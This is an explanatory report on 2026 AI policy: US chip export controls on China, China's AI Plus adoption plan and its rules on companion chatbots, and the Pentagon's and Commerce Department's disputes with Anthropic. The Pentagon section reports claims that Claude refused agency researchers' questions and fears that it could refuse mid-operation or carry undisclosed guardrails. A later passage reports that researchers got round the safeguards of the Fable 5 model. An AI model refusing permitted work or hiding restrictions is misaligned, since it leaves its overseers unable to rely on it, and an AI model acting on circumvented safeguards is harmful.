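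The Commerce Department's announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), unusually says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. The stated reason was to stop Chinese firms from getting around existing controls. Trump himself mostly described his advisers rather than giving a reason. Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to China as Trump Meets Xi* quotes him as saying that one side wanted to be friendly with China, the other wanted "a blowup", and both views were acceptable.

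He didn't side entirely with either. He kept Lutnick and lobbied for Huang, whom Nvidia's board reinstated 11 days after he resigned. Morrison Foerster's list of changes doesn't include an end to licensed H200 sales in China. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). By December he and a fellow Republican chairman, Brian Mast, wanted Congress to pass new export-control legislation before the end of the year, according to Daily Sabah's *Nvidia chief grilled over China espionage fears, nat'l security risks*. A law would be harder for the White House to undo than a rule.

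### What 10,000 H200s would add

Nvidia's specifications show why the H200 decision mattered more than the H20 decision:

| | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit operations per second | 148 trillion | 989 trillion |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 terabytes per second | 4.8 terabytes per second |

Suppose a Chinese developer has 20,000 H20s and buys 10,000 H200s. Together, the old chips can perform at most 2.96 quintillion operations per second, and the new ones 9.89 quintillion. The purchase raises the developer's peak computing power to about 4.3 times what it was. A training run that took 100 days on the old chips would take about 30 on the new ones, if both ran at the same fraction of their peak speed.

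The gain is smaller for running a finished model, which often depends more on how fast chips can read their memory. Total memory bandwidth rises by 60 per cent, from 80,000 to 128,000 terabytes per second. The H200s would therefore help most with training new models, the use that most worries opponents of the sales.

Officials compare chips by total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The 10,000 chips in the example would total 158 million, about 13 times the November rule's limit of 12 million. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia was reportedly preparing 82,000 chips two weeks after the White House announcement. If all were H200s, their combined score would be more than 100 times that limit.

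### The case for selling

Huang and Sacks argue that a ban protects Nvidia's Chinese competitors. If Chinese developers can't buy American chips, they have to buy from Huawei, which then has the money and customers to improve its products. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports that Huang also sees licensed sales as a way to preserve American influence. Developers write their programs with Nvidia's software, and switching to another company's chips takes time. If China relied on Nvidia, it would be slower to build a complete industry of its own, and Washington could threaten to cut it off in a crisis. The revenue would also pay for research on the next generation of chips. According to Associated Press' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Tells House Panel* (2026), Huang accepts some limits and planned to tell Congress that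 not every sale should go ahead.

The revenue argument depends on whether Nvidia has chips to spare. If it can already sell everything its suppliers make, each chip that goes to China is one fewer for another customer, and the gain in revenue is only the difference in price. American developers would also have less computing power.

A larger problem with the dependence argument is that a supplier has to seem reliable to keep a customer dependent, and American policy has changed too often for that. Huang himself said in July 2025 that the Chinese military would not build its systems on American chips because Washington could cut off the supply at any time, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. The H20 ban that April had just shown that the danger was real. Beijing can apply the same reasoning to the whole economy, and its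 limits on H200 purchases suggest that it has.

Chinese companies are less cautious than their government. They applied to buy H200s and rented restricted chips abroad, so they evidently still preferred Nvidia's products. If Beijing allowed sales, they might keep the companies dependent on Nvidia for some years.

### The case for denial

Opponents of the sales argue that computing power limits what Chinese developers can do. With fewer good chips, these developers train fewer and smaller models and have less capacity to run them. That would delay Chinese frontier models and their military uses, and prolong the American lead. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, says that America should sell China neither powerful chips nor the equipment to make them. His company competes with Chinese developers, so he, like Huang, has a commercial interest in the decision.

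China does seem to be short of advanced AI chips. In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Even generously assuming that each was as good as an H200, 82,000 H200s would equal about two fifths of Huawei's annual output. The H200 is between six and seven times as powerful as the H20, which Beijing claims Chinese chips can match. But the production estimate is more than a year old, and the administration had reason to make Huawei look weak while defending its own policy. A large increase in Chinese output since then would considerably weaken the case for denying China H200s.

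Smuggling is the main evidence that denying China the chips has failed. David Peters, the BIS official who oversees enforcement, told Congress in February 2026 that smuggling was "going on". A lawmaker at the same hearing cited a Reuters report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Nvidia's most advanced chip, probably in breach of the controls. Huang denied for years that anybody diverted chips to China, but in December he spoke of "too many points of leakages" between the factory and the final user.

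If the report about DeepSeek is correct, its model's performance shows what Chinese developers can do when some American chips get past the export controls, not how well they do without them. The report also suggests that more than three years after the first controls, a leading Chinese company still found foreign chips worth the legal risk. The controls haven't kept all American chips out of China, but the evidence doesn't show that they were useless.

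The effect of chip denial on the Chinese military is harder to judge, because a single weapons project may need far fewer chips than a frontier model. Licensed sales offer little protection against military use. EconoTimes' *Meeks Says Nvidia’s Advanced-Chip Sales to China Face More Scrutiny in 2027* (2026) reports that Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Teter knew of no checks on H200s after they arrived in China.

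Much of the disagreement is about timing. Withholding chips from China does the most good in the first few years, before Chinese factories catch up, whereas the benefits of keeping China dependent on American chips accumulate slowly. Somebody who expects AI to automate AI research in 2027 therefore has good reason to withhold the chips now and worry about Huawei later. For those who expect AGI in the 2040s, the bigger worry should be that withholding chips will delay China only briefly and leave it with a stronger chip industry by then.

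### Rare earths as leverage

China can also withhold supplies that other countries need. It refines around nine tenths of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in the magnets in electric motors, missiles and many other machines. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, Beijing began requiring export licences for seven of these metals, and foreign factories soon ran short of magnets. Lutnick's statement that the H20 reversal was part of a deal over magnets is the clearest evidence that this pressure changed an American decision about AI chips.

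Beijing announced much wider controls in October 2025. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea later that month, Beijing suspended the controls for a year, and Washington suspended a rule that would have extended the Entity List to subsidiaries of the companies on it. Meeks complained in July 2026 that BIS had added no Chinese company to the list since October, the longest gap in more than a decade. AsiaOne cites an earlier Reuters report that the department had held back more than 100 proposed additions, including DeepSeek, as the administration tried to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

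Officials did not always admit that chips were negotiable. After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, called advanced chips "crown jewels" and said they had not been part of the talks, according to ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead*. The November rule, which came out three days before the two presidents met and while their trade truce was still in force, also shows that rare earths don't give Beijing a veto. Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day, but its account of the meeting did not mention chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The dispute over rare earths remained unresolved, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026).

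The United States and China each weaken their own leverage by using it. American chip controls gave China a reason to subsidise Huawei, and Chinese controls on rare earths gave the United States a reason to pay for mines and refineries outside China. New refineries and chip factories take years to build, so for now each country can still seriously harm the other.

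## China's plan to spread AI through the economy and control its cultural effects

American chip controls limit the computing power that Chinese developers have for training new models, but do less to stop Chinese factories, schools and offices from using existing ones. In August 2025 the Chinese government adopted a national plan, "AI Plus", to make that use nearly universal. Less than eight months later, it issued rules to stop users from becoming too attached to some AI services.

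### How Beijing decides

The Politburo, the two dozen or so officials at the top of the Communist Party, sets the general direction, with Xi Jinping having the most influence. The State Council, China's cabinet, turns that direction into instructions for ministries and provinces. Ministries write plans for their own sectors, and local governments choose what to fund. Superiors judge local officials partly on whether they meet targets, which encourages them to act quickly but also to report flattering statistics.

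Outsiders see very little of the first stage. The best evidence comes from the Politburo's study sessions. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, describes these as regular two-hour meetings on a subject that Xi considers a priority. State media publish a summary afterwards. The Politburo has held two sessions on AI. At the first, in October 2018, Xi called AI a strategic technology that would affect whether China could seize the opportunities of a new industrial revolution, according to World Journal's *「人工智能」主題 兩次進入中共中央政治局的集體學習議程*.

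At the second, on 25 April 2025, Xi stressed that China should achieve superiority in AI, improve its own chips and software, and use AI to speed up scientific research. He also warned of risks and called for new laws and better monitoring, according to a translation by a Georgetown University research centre (CSET, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo*, 2025). *Xi urges sound AI advancement* (Cao, 2025), in the state newspaper China Daily, reported that the country was seeking a first-mover advantage. Nobody outside the Politburo learned which options it had rejected or whether anyone had disagreed.

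These statements make it hard to argue that China cares only about applications. A commentary in the South China Morning Post observed that AI Plus stops short of pursuing AGI. But a plan about adoption would likely focus on existing products, so the omission is weak evidence of what Beijing wants its best laboratories to build.

### What AI Plus contains

The State Council approved the plan on 21 August 2025 and published it five days later. CSET's *Opinions of the State Council* (2025) gives the full text in English. It covers six fields:

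| Field | Examples of what the government wants |
|---|---|
| Science and technology | AI models for research, shared scientific data |
| Industry | AI in factory design and production, farm machinery, finance and logistics |
| Consumption | AI phones, connected cars, household robots, companion apps |
| Daily life | Virtual teachers, help with medical diagnosis, care for the elderly |
| Government | City management, paperwork, public security, control of online information |
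| Global cooperation | Open-source models, help for poorer countries |

The State Council wants the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. It wants China to be a fully "intelligent" economy and society by 2035. The plan doesn't define the penetration rate, which could mean the share of people, firms or devices, so officials who have to report success can choose whichever measure is easiest to meet.

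The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the main economic planning ministry, coordinates the work. The government offers public investment, state purchases and trial sites where firms can test applications. It wants to link data centres into a national network, move more computing to western China, where land and electricity are cheap, and open more publicly funded data to developers. It also wants universities to give students credit for contributing to open-source software, and officials to tolerate some failed trials, which matters because a failed project can end an official's career.

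Ministries have since added plans for energy, education and manufacturing. The manufacturing plan includes choosing 1,000 model enterprises for others to copy, according to CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*.

By October 2026 officials were reporting success. Xinhua's *China to launch initiative to boost employment amid AI advances* (2026) put the core AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $178 billion), with over 6,200 companies, and adoption in "key industries" at above 80 per cent. The 80 per cent figure doesn't show that China passed its 2027 target early, because the target measures something different. 24 Chasa's *КМГ*, a Bulgarian report that relays Chinese state media, says that a little over 30 per cent of manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan had deployed AI by the end of 2025. Both figures may be correct,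 because an industry can count as an adopter when its largest firms use AI somewhere, even if most of its factories don't. Neither figure measures how much AI increased output.

### Growth and the danger to jobs

China has strong economic reasons to spread AI quickly. Its workforce is ageing, a long property slump has weakened spending, and in March 2026 the government set a growth target of 4.5 to 5 per cent, its lowest since 1991. China Daily presented AI Plus as a response to AI's growing ability to cut costs and raise productivity. China also makes a very wide range of goods, so it has more places than most countries to try AI in production.

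The same plan threatens jobs in a country that already has too few for its young people. Youth unemployment was 16.3 per cent in January 2026, and a record 12.7 million graduates were due to enter the labour market that year, according to The Straits Times' *As employment pressures grow, China turns to AI to create new jobs*. Researchers at Peking University studied more than a million online job advertisements from 2018 to 2024 and found that recruitment fell more in occupations more exposed to AI, such as accounting, editing and programming. The Straits Times' *Xi’s AI ambitions collide with China’s fragile employment market* reports the study and adds that the Party derives much of its legitimacy from rising living standards. Xi therefore has good reason to fear high unemployment among graduates.

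China's labour arbitrators acted before its ministries did. In 2025 they ruled that an employer who replaces a worker with AI has made a business decision for profit, so it can't treat the change as an event beyond its control. The employer must try to retrain or reassign the worker before dismissal. This protects people who already have jobs but not graduates whom companies never hire, and the fall in job advertisements suggests that much of the harm may come from reduced hiring.

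In January 2026 the labour ministry promised a policy on AI and employment. In June a five-year employment plan ordered officials to track the jobs that AI creates and destroys. Stan (2026), in *China's five-year plan targets AI's impact on jobs*, called this a political hedge on the government's own AI programme. The promised policy came out on 23 October and sets 18 tasks, including training, better social insurance for people without steady jobs, early warning of job losses, and a mechanism for assessing the employment risks of adopting AI. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) mentions no limit on how many workers a company may replace. If officials can delay a project when an assessment finds a serious risk, the policy could slow adoption considerably. If they can only record the risk and offer training, it will mainly help people after they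 have lost their jobs.

### Whether invention or adoption decides national power

AI Plus is a large bet that a country gains more from using AI widely than from inventing the best model. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes the historical case for this bet in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which have uses in almost every industry but need many other changes before they bring much benefit. A factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor gained little until its managers had rearranged the machines. Making such changes throughout an economy takes decades, so the country that invents the technology may not benefit most.

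Ding compares three industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in new industries such as chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding argues that this happened because Americans spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through many industries, helped by schools that trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers. In the 1980s many people expected Japan to overtake the United States because it led in consumer electronics and memory chips. It didn't, and Ding credits the wider use of computers across the American economy. He concludes that a country needs a broad supply of people who can adapt a new technology to local uses, even if it has fewer star inventors. In earlier work he argued that China was better at producing innovations than at spreading them, which would make AI Plus an attempt to fix a real weakness.

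Three cases are a small sample, and other things also distinguished the winners, such as America's size. The theory also assumes that followers can get the technology and have time to learn how to use it. Sytsma's RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) examines what happens if those assumptions fail. A country has a decisive economic advantage when its lead in AI reinforces itself so strongly that a follower can't restore the balance on its own. The term covers only economic dominance, and whether that would bring military or political control is a separate question.

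His model follows the gap between a leader and a follower in the quality of their AI and in how widely they deploy it. Imitation shrinks both gaps. Two feedbacks widen them, because deployment provides experience that improves the AI, and better AI is easier to deploy. Suppose imitation removes a share a of the quality gap and a share b of the deployment gap each year. Let β be the strength with which deployment improves quality, and ρ the strength with which quality increases deployment. If chips are plentiful, the lead keeps growing when

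βρ > ab.

For example, suppose a and b are both 0.2 and the two gaps start equal. If β and ρ are both 0.1, each gap loses 20 per cent a year to imitation and regains 10 per cent, so the lead fades. If β and ρ are both 0.3, each gap loses 20 per cent and regains 30 per cent, so the lead grows even without a sudden breakthrough.

When a country has too few chips, having more willing users doesn't increase deployment. The AI leader's advantage then grows mainly through money, because higher income buys more chips, which allow more deployment, which improves the AI and raises income again. China has hundreds of millions of potential users but seems to be short of advanced chips, so its large market may not improve its AI as much as AI Plus assumes.

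A third possibility is that better AI directly speeds up AI research, so a lead in quality would grow even if both countries deployed AI equally widely.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen values. The lead reinforced itself in about four fifths of the runs, and in about half the leader was at least 100 times richer than the follower within 20 years. These proportions are not probabilities, because they depend partly on the range he chose for the self-improving AI parameter. He drew it evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, and any value above zero makes the quality lead grow by itself, so about five eighths of the runs began with the condition most favourable to permanent dominance.

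The other 1,500 or so are more informative about ordinary competition. Sytsma's totals imply that more than half of them ended in convergence, and only 82 produced a hundredfold gap. In 80 of those 82, the main cause was the leader's reinvestment in hardware, while the other two depended on the feedback between deployment and quality alone. Without self-improving AI, the model gives considerable support to the view that technological leads fade, though a smaller permanent lead is still possible.

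| Circumstances | What matters most | Prospects for a country that adopts AI widely but trails in invention |
|---|---|---|
| AI needs people to adapt it, and rivals can copy it quickly | Adoption, as Ding argues | It can catch up or overtake |
| Use improves AI, or pays for chips, faster than rivals can copy | Adoption and hardware together | Good only if it has enough chips |
| AI speeds its own improvement faster than knowledge of it spreads | Invention | It falls further behind |

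Much of the disagreement depends on whether AGI would still need the engineers who are central to Ding's theory. Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and that countries can deploy it reliably. Such a system could do much of the adapting itself, redesigning a factory's work as well as carrying it out. China's effort to train people in AI would then matter less than its supply of chips and electricity. Ding's account of slow and uneven adoption better fits today's less dependable systems.

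The AI-assisted acceleration that METR found at Anthropic is some evidence for the last row of the table. But the leader extends its lead only if its rivals don't soon get similar help from their own models. Open-source releases and stolen or copied methods would all shrink that lead.

How a follower should respond also depends on whether AI can improve itself. Sytsma simulated a follower that restricts the leader's hardware and slows its research once the leader is five times richer. Among cases that would otherwise have reached a hundredfold gap, medium-strength restrictions prevented it in 67.5 per cent of those without self-improving AI, but in only 6.2 per cent of those with it. If China expects to be the follower, rare-earth controls might help it if AI cannot improve itself. With self-improving AI, China would have to act much earlier or have strong research of its own, so spreading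 existing models through the economy would be a poor substitute.

China's results so far don't show which of the two accounts is right. Growth has slowed while AI use has risen, but the property slump explains much of the slowdown, and on Ding's view AI's benefits should take longer than a year to appear. A better test would be whether small and medium-sized firms reorganise their work around AI by 2030, and whether China's income then gains on America's even if the best models are still American.

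### What the rules on human-like AI require

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, published draft rules on human-like AI in December 2025. The rules seemed to cover almost any chatbot that imitated human conversation and engaged users emotionally. Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out that their effect would depend on whether they applied only to companion chatbots or to virtually all chatbots.

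The CAC and four other bodies, including the NDRC and the police ministry, issued the final version on 10 April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July. It applies to services for the public that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide ongoing emotional interaction. It excludes customer service, question-answering, work assistants, education and research where they don't involve such interaction. The new rules therefore don't cover most of what AI Plus promotes, though older AI regulations still apply.

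Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) sets out the duties article by article. In the order in which a provider meets them, the main ones are:

1. **Before launch.** The provider must check its training data, plan for emergencies, assess the service's safety and send the assessment to the provincial internet regulator. App stores must confirm that it has done so. It needs a further assessment when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.
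2. **When somebody signs up.** The provider must collect the user's age and the details of a guardian or emergency contact. It may not offer any minor a virtual partner or family member. Children under 14 need a parent's consent for other human-like services.
3. **During use.** Users must know that they are talking to AI, and must get a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. Minors get a separate version with time limits, and their parents can block characters and see summaries of use. A user who wants to leave must be able to do so without the companion trying to prolong the conversation.
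4. **If something goes wrong.** The provider must warn users who show signs of dependence. If it detects a danger to life, such as an intention to commit suicide, it must intervene and contact the guardian or emergency contact.

The provider must not design a service to replace real relationships, control users psychologically or make them addicted. It also must not flatter users until they become dependent, or manipulate their emotions so that they make decisions against their own interests. These duties apply to adults as well as children, and elderly users must get extra guidance. Using sensitive personal information from conversations to train models generally requires separate consent.

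The harms are plausible, though their scale is uncertain. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors in which over 20 per cent tended to depend on AI instead of thinking for themselves. A similar share preferred talking only to AI over talking to real people. The survey can't show whether AI made these children withdraw or lonely children were more likely to use it.

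Dependence is also difficult to measure. The safety assessment has no separate category for it, so regulators have to infer it from signs such as hours of use. If a widower talks to an AI companion for three hours a day, they can't tell from the hours alone whether he is avoiding his friends or has none left.

### Companions and the Party's hold on opinion

The same article that forbids emotional manipulation also forbids content that incites subversion, undermines national unity, violates "socialist core values" or promotes "historical nihilism", the Party's term for historical accounts that discredit it. Training data must respect the same values. Chinese law already imposed similar limits on other AI services, so this part of the rules mostly extends existing censorship.

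AI companions present censors with a new problem. Censors can delete an article or a public post, but users read a companion's replies in private and may trust them more than a newspaper. A service that a million people used for comfort every evening could change what they thought of their families, employers or government without anyone else seeing its replies. The Party has long tried to prevent independent organisations from gaining that sort of influence.

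To protect users, a company has to analyse very personal conversations for signs of suicidal intentions or growing dependence. The rules restrict sharing these conversations with third parties, except where the law provides for it. The same monitoring could also help the state find people with forbidden opinions.

The psychological protections are still more than a pretext for censorship. The Carnegie Endowment judged that the draft moved well beyond the earlier focus on content control. If censorship were the only aim, the government would have had little reason to write rules about time limits, exit buttons or virtual girlfriends.

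### How companies and users responded

China's two largest consumer AI apps are ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, which had roughly 345 million and 166 million monthly users in March 2026. In early July, both companies announced that they would close the feature that let users create their own AI characters. Tencent had closed the one in its Yuanbao app on 30 June. The most popular characters included virtual boyfriends and girlfriends, unlicensed therapists and imitations of pop stars, according to The Straits Times' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules*. All three companies kept their general assistants.

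Some users had spent years training a character to talk like a dead relative, and they got about ten days' notice that they would lose it. Just Security found grief and anger on Chinese social media, but also relief among parents of young children. Doubao let users export their conversations before it deleted the data in October.

The rules didn't require the companies to remove these characters for adults. Doubao cited "product adjustment", and an industry observer quoted in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) said the firms might also have wanted to spend less on features that earned little. Fear of the regulator probably mattered more, given the timing. The largest fine is only 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), but the authorities can also suspend a service or stop it from registering new users. For a company with 345 million monthly users,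 closing one feature was an easy way to avoid a dispute over what counts as ongoing emotional interaction.

Closing the features moved some of the demand elsewhere. ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its separate companion app. Only four characters remain in Maoxiang's mode for minors, all teachers or homework helpers. But its privacy policy provides only that the company "may" verify a user's age, and a child can register with an adult's phone number or identity card. Smaller companion apps also kept running. If users move to these, they will be using services that comply less strictly than the companies that closed their features.

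### Companion rules in democracies

American states have focused on minors and immediate dangers. California requires companion services to disclose that they are AI when a reasonable person might be misled, to have procedures for suicidal users, and to remind known minors to take a break every three hours. New York has similar rules on disclosure and suicide. From January 2027, laws in Oregon and Washington will also forbid some manipulative techniques aimed at minors, such as a companion pretending to feel abandoned. No American law has a general ban on making adults emotionally dependent. The Federal Trade Commission demanded information from seven companies in September 2025, but according to Just Security, its inquiry had led to no rule, settlement or enforcement action nearly a year later.

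The European Union has no separate rules for AI companions. Its AI Act bans AI systems that manipulate people, or exploit their age or disability, in ways likely to cause significant harm. In 2023, Italy's data-protection authority used privacy law to order Replika, an American companion app, to stop processing Italians' data.

American governments mostly act through lawsuits and penalties after a product is on sale, so a family may have to suffer a loss before anything changes. China checks services before release, which can prevent harm but also leads companies to withdraw things that users value. A democracy could copy the time limits and safety assessments without the political censorship. It would have more trouble with a broad ban on dependence, because a court would want a precise line between comfort and addiction.

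### Which aim has prevailed

AI Plus encourages companion apps and endorses AI for "emotional comfort and companionship". Within a year, other parts of the government had made such apps riskier to offer. Social and political control took priority over adoption here, at a fairly low economic cost. Just Security cites an industry estimate that AI companions were worth 50 billion yuan in 2025, about 4 per cent of the figure officials give for the core AI industry.

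The government loosened its controls where they would have done more economic harm. It excluded work assistants, education and customer service from the final rules because it is counting on those uses to raise productivity. It has also put adoption ahead of job protection so far. The State Council ordered the rapid spread of AI 14 months before it issued its policy on the resulting job losses, and that policy relies largely on monitoring, training and support. Of the government's aims, self-reliance has most clearly slowed adoption, because Beijing has discouraged companies from buying American chips that would let them run more AI.

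This order of priorities could change if unemployment rose sharply or if general assistants replaced the AI companions that companies have closed. Someone who uses Doubao to write business letters can also confide in it about a failing marriage, and nobody has settled when that becomes a relationship covered by the companion rules. If regulators decided that the rules covered such use, they would have to impose them on the country's most popular AI app just as the 2027 adoption target fell due.

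## The United States government's disputes with Anthropic in 2026

An American president can't count on companies to be as accommodating as ByteDance and Alibaba, which closed popular features of their AI apps before Chinese regulators had told them to. Two disputes with Anthropic showed this in 2026. In February the company refused to let the armed forces use its Claude models without restrictions. Officials thought its limits were too strict, and the Pentagon moved to exclude it from military work. In June officials thought Anthropic's limits were too weak, and the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using its two newest models. Anthropic then switched them off for everybody.

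### What the Pentagon wanted

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude in military operations in 2024. It signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited the department from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

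Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the following events from a later court opinion. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's Dario Amodei and gave him three days to accept the wording. Amodei refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "supply chain risk", a label the government normally keeps for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

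Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out that Hegseth's department could have taken the milder step of winding down its relationship with Anthropic through ordinary procurement. It would have lost Claude either way, but the designation also stopped its contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. In the first announcements, which went even further, President Trump and Hegseth told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products permanently and banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

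### Why neither side gave way

The Department of War had some evidence that officers planning an operation at short notice could find that a supplier's terms forbade part of it. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected that a potential operation would breach its terms. The department feared that people might die if the model refused to cooperate in the middle of an operation.

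The government also said in court that it distrusted Anthropic and feared undisclosed guardrails, according to Lawfare. A company can't easily change how a missile behaves after delivering it, but an AI developer can retrain a model or add new restrictions. The Pentagon also has a constitutional argument. Voters can remove a president who misuses the army, but they have no say over Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and if each supplier set its own conditions, the army would have to fight under many different private rules.

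Anthropic feared that the government would use its models for mass surveillance or in autonomous armed drones. A contract that allows "any lawful use" gives weak protection against either. American agencies can legally buy a lot of commercial data about where people go and what they read, and a capable model could turn it into profiles of millions of citizens without breaking laws written for human analysts. A model that makes occasional mistakes in office work could kill the wrong people if it were used in an armed drone. Anthropic can't inspect classified operations, so its contract was its main protection.

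The two sides disagree about what Anthropic forbade. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces an interview that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, gave to CNBC on 20 November. He said Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which is much broader than the two prohibitions in the court's account. If Michael is right, much of the defence industry could hardly use Claude, whereas most military work was open to it if the court's account is complete.

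OpenAI's account of its own Pentagon contracts suggests that the department could accept the limits Anthropic wanted. OpenAI says those contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The wording of the contracts may leave the department more freedom than OpenAI implies. But if OpenAI's description is roughly accurate, the quarrel with Anthropic was largely about who would interpret the limits and how little the two sides trusted each other.

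### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
| First decision | 26 March: suspended the government's action | 8 April: refused to suspend it |
| Main ruling | August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
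| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin called the government's written justification "slim". She found that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising them, and that this violated its right to free speech.

The Washington judges gave the military more freedom to act. In April they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of courts managing the supply of military AI during a war. In September they accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the law is concerned with "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront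 enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

The majority is right that a refusal in combat is equally dangerous whether or not the supplier gave warning of it. But a department that knows a supplier's limits can plan around them or buy elsewhere, which it can't do with a saboteur. The ruling may also discourage other suppliers from disclosing their restrictions, if stating one openly can get a company blacklisted. Undisclosed restrictions were one of the things the Pentagon said it feared.

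On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request. The government opposed it on 18 November. Morse (2026) writes in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

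The Pentagon has found it hard to stop using Claude. It used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed, according to the CNBC report that Freedom Bunker relays. The 180 days ran out on 2 September, but the department was still moving classified work to other suppliers on 11 September, according to Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. This fits poorly with the claim that Claude was too unreliable for war, though a military may have to keep using a tool it distrusts until it has a replacement.

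The September ruling doesn't stop the rest of the government from buying Anthropic's products. On 1 December unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that the company had begun offering Mythos 5.2, its cybersecurity model, to vetted public-sector security teams through Amazon's cloud for the US government. Michael had told CNBC in May that Mythos was a separate matter because it could find and repair weaknesses in software.

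### The order of 12 June

That ability led to the second dispute. When Anthropic introduced Mythos in April, it said the model was too dangerous for general release and supplied it only to selected organisations so they could repair their own systems. On 9 June it released two versions of a successor, Mythos 5 for trusted partners and Fable 5 for the public. Fable 5 had safeguards meant to block requests that could help a hacker. Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times, and a person close to the company said nobody objected.

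Relations were already strained. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, cite a Washington Post report that the government had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos and that Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut it off when asked, according to a person close to the company. But the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out.

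The fullest accounts of what happened next are Herrera and Nolan's, Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and POLITICO's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). Much of their reporting relies on anonymous sources.

| Washington time | What happened | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 11 June | Andy Jassy, who runs Amazon, tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers have got round Fable's safeguards | Unnamed people familiar with Amazon |
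| Thursday evening to Friday morning | At least five other companies contact officials | Unnamed sources |
| Friday morning | Bessent, the cyber director Sean Cairncross and the chief of staff Susie Wiles discuss a response | Unnamed officials |
| About noon | The White House asks to speak to Amodei | A person close to Anthropic |
| About 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | A person close to Anthropic |
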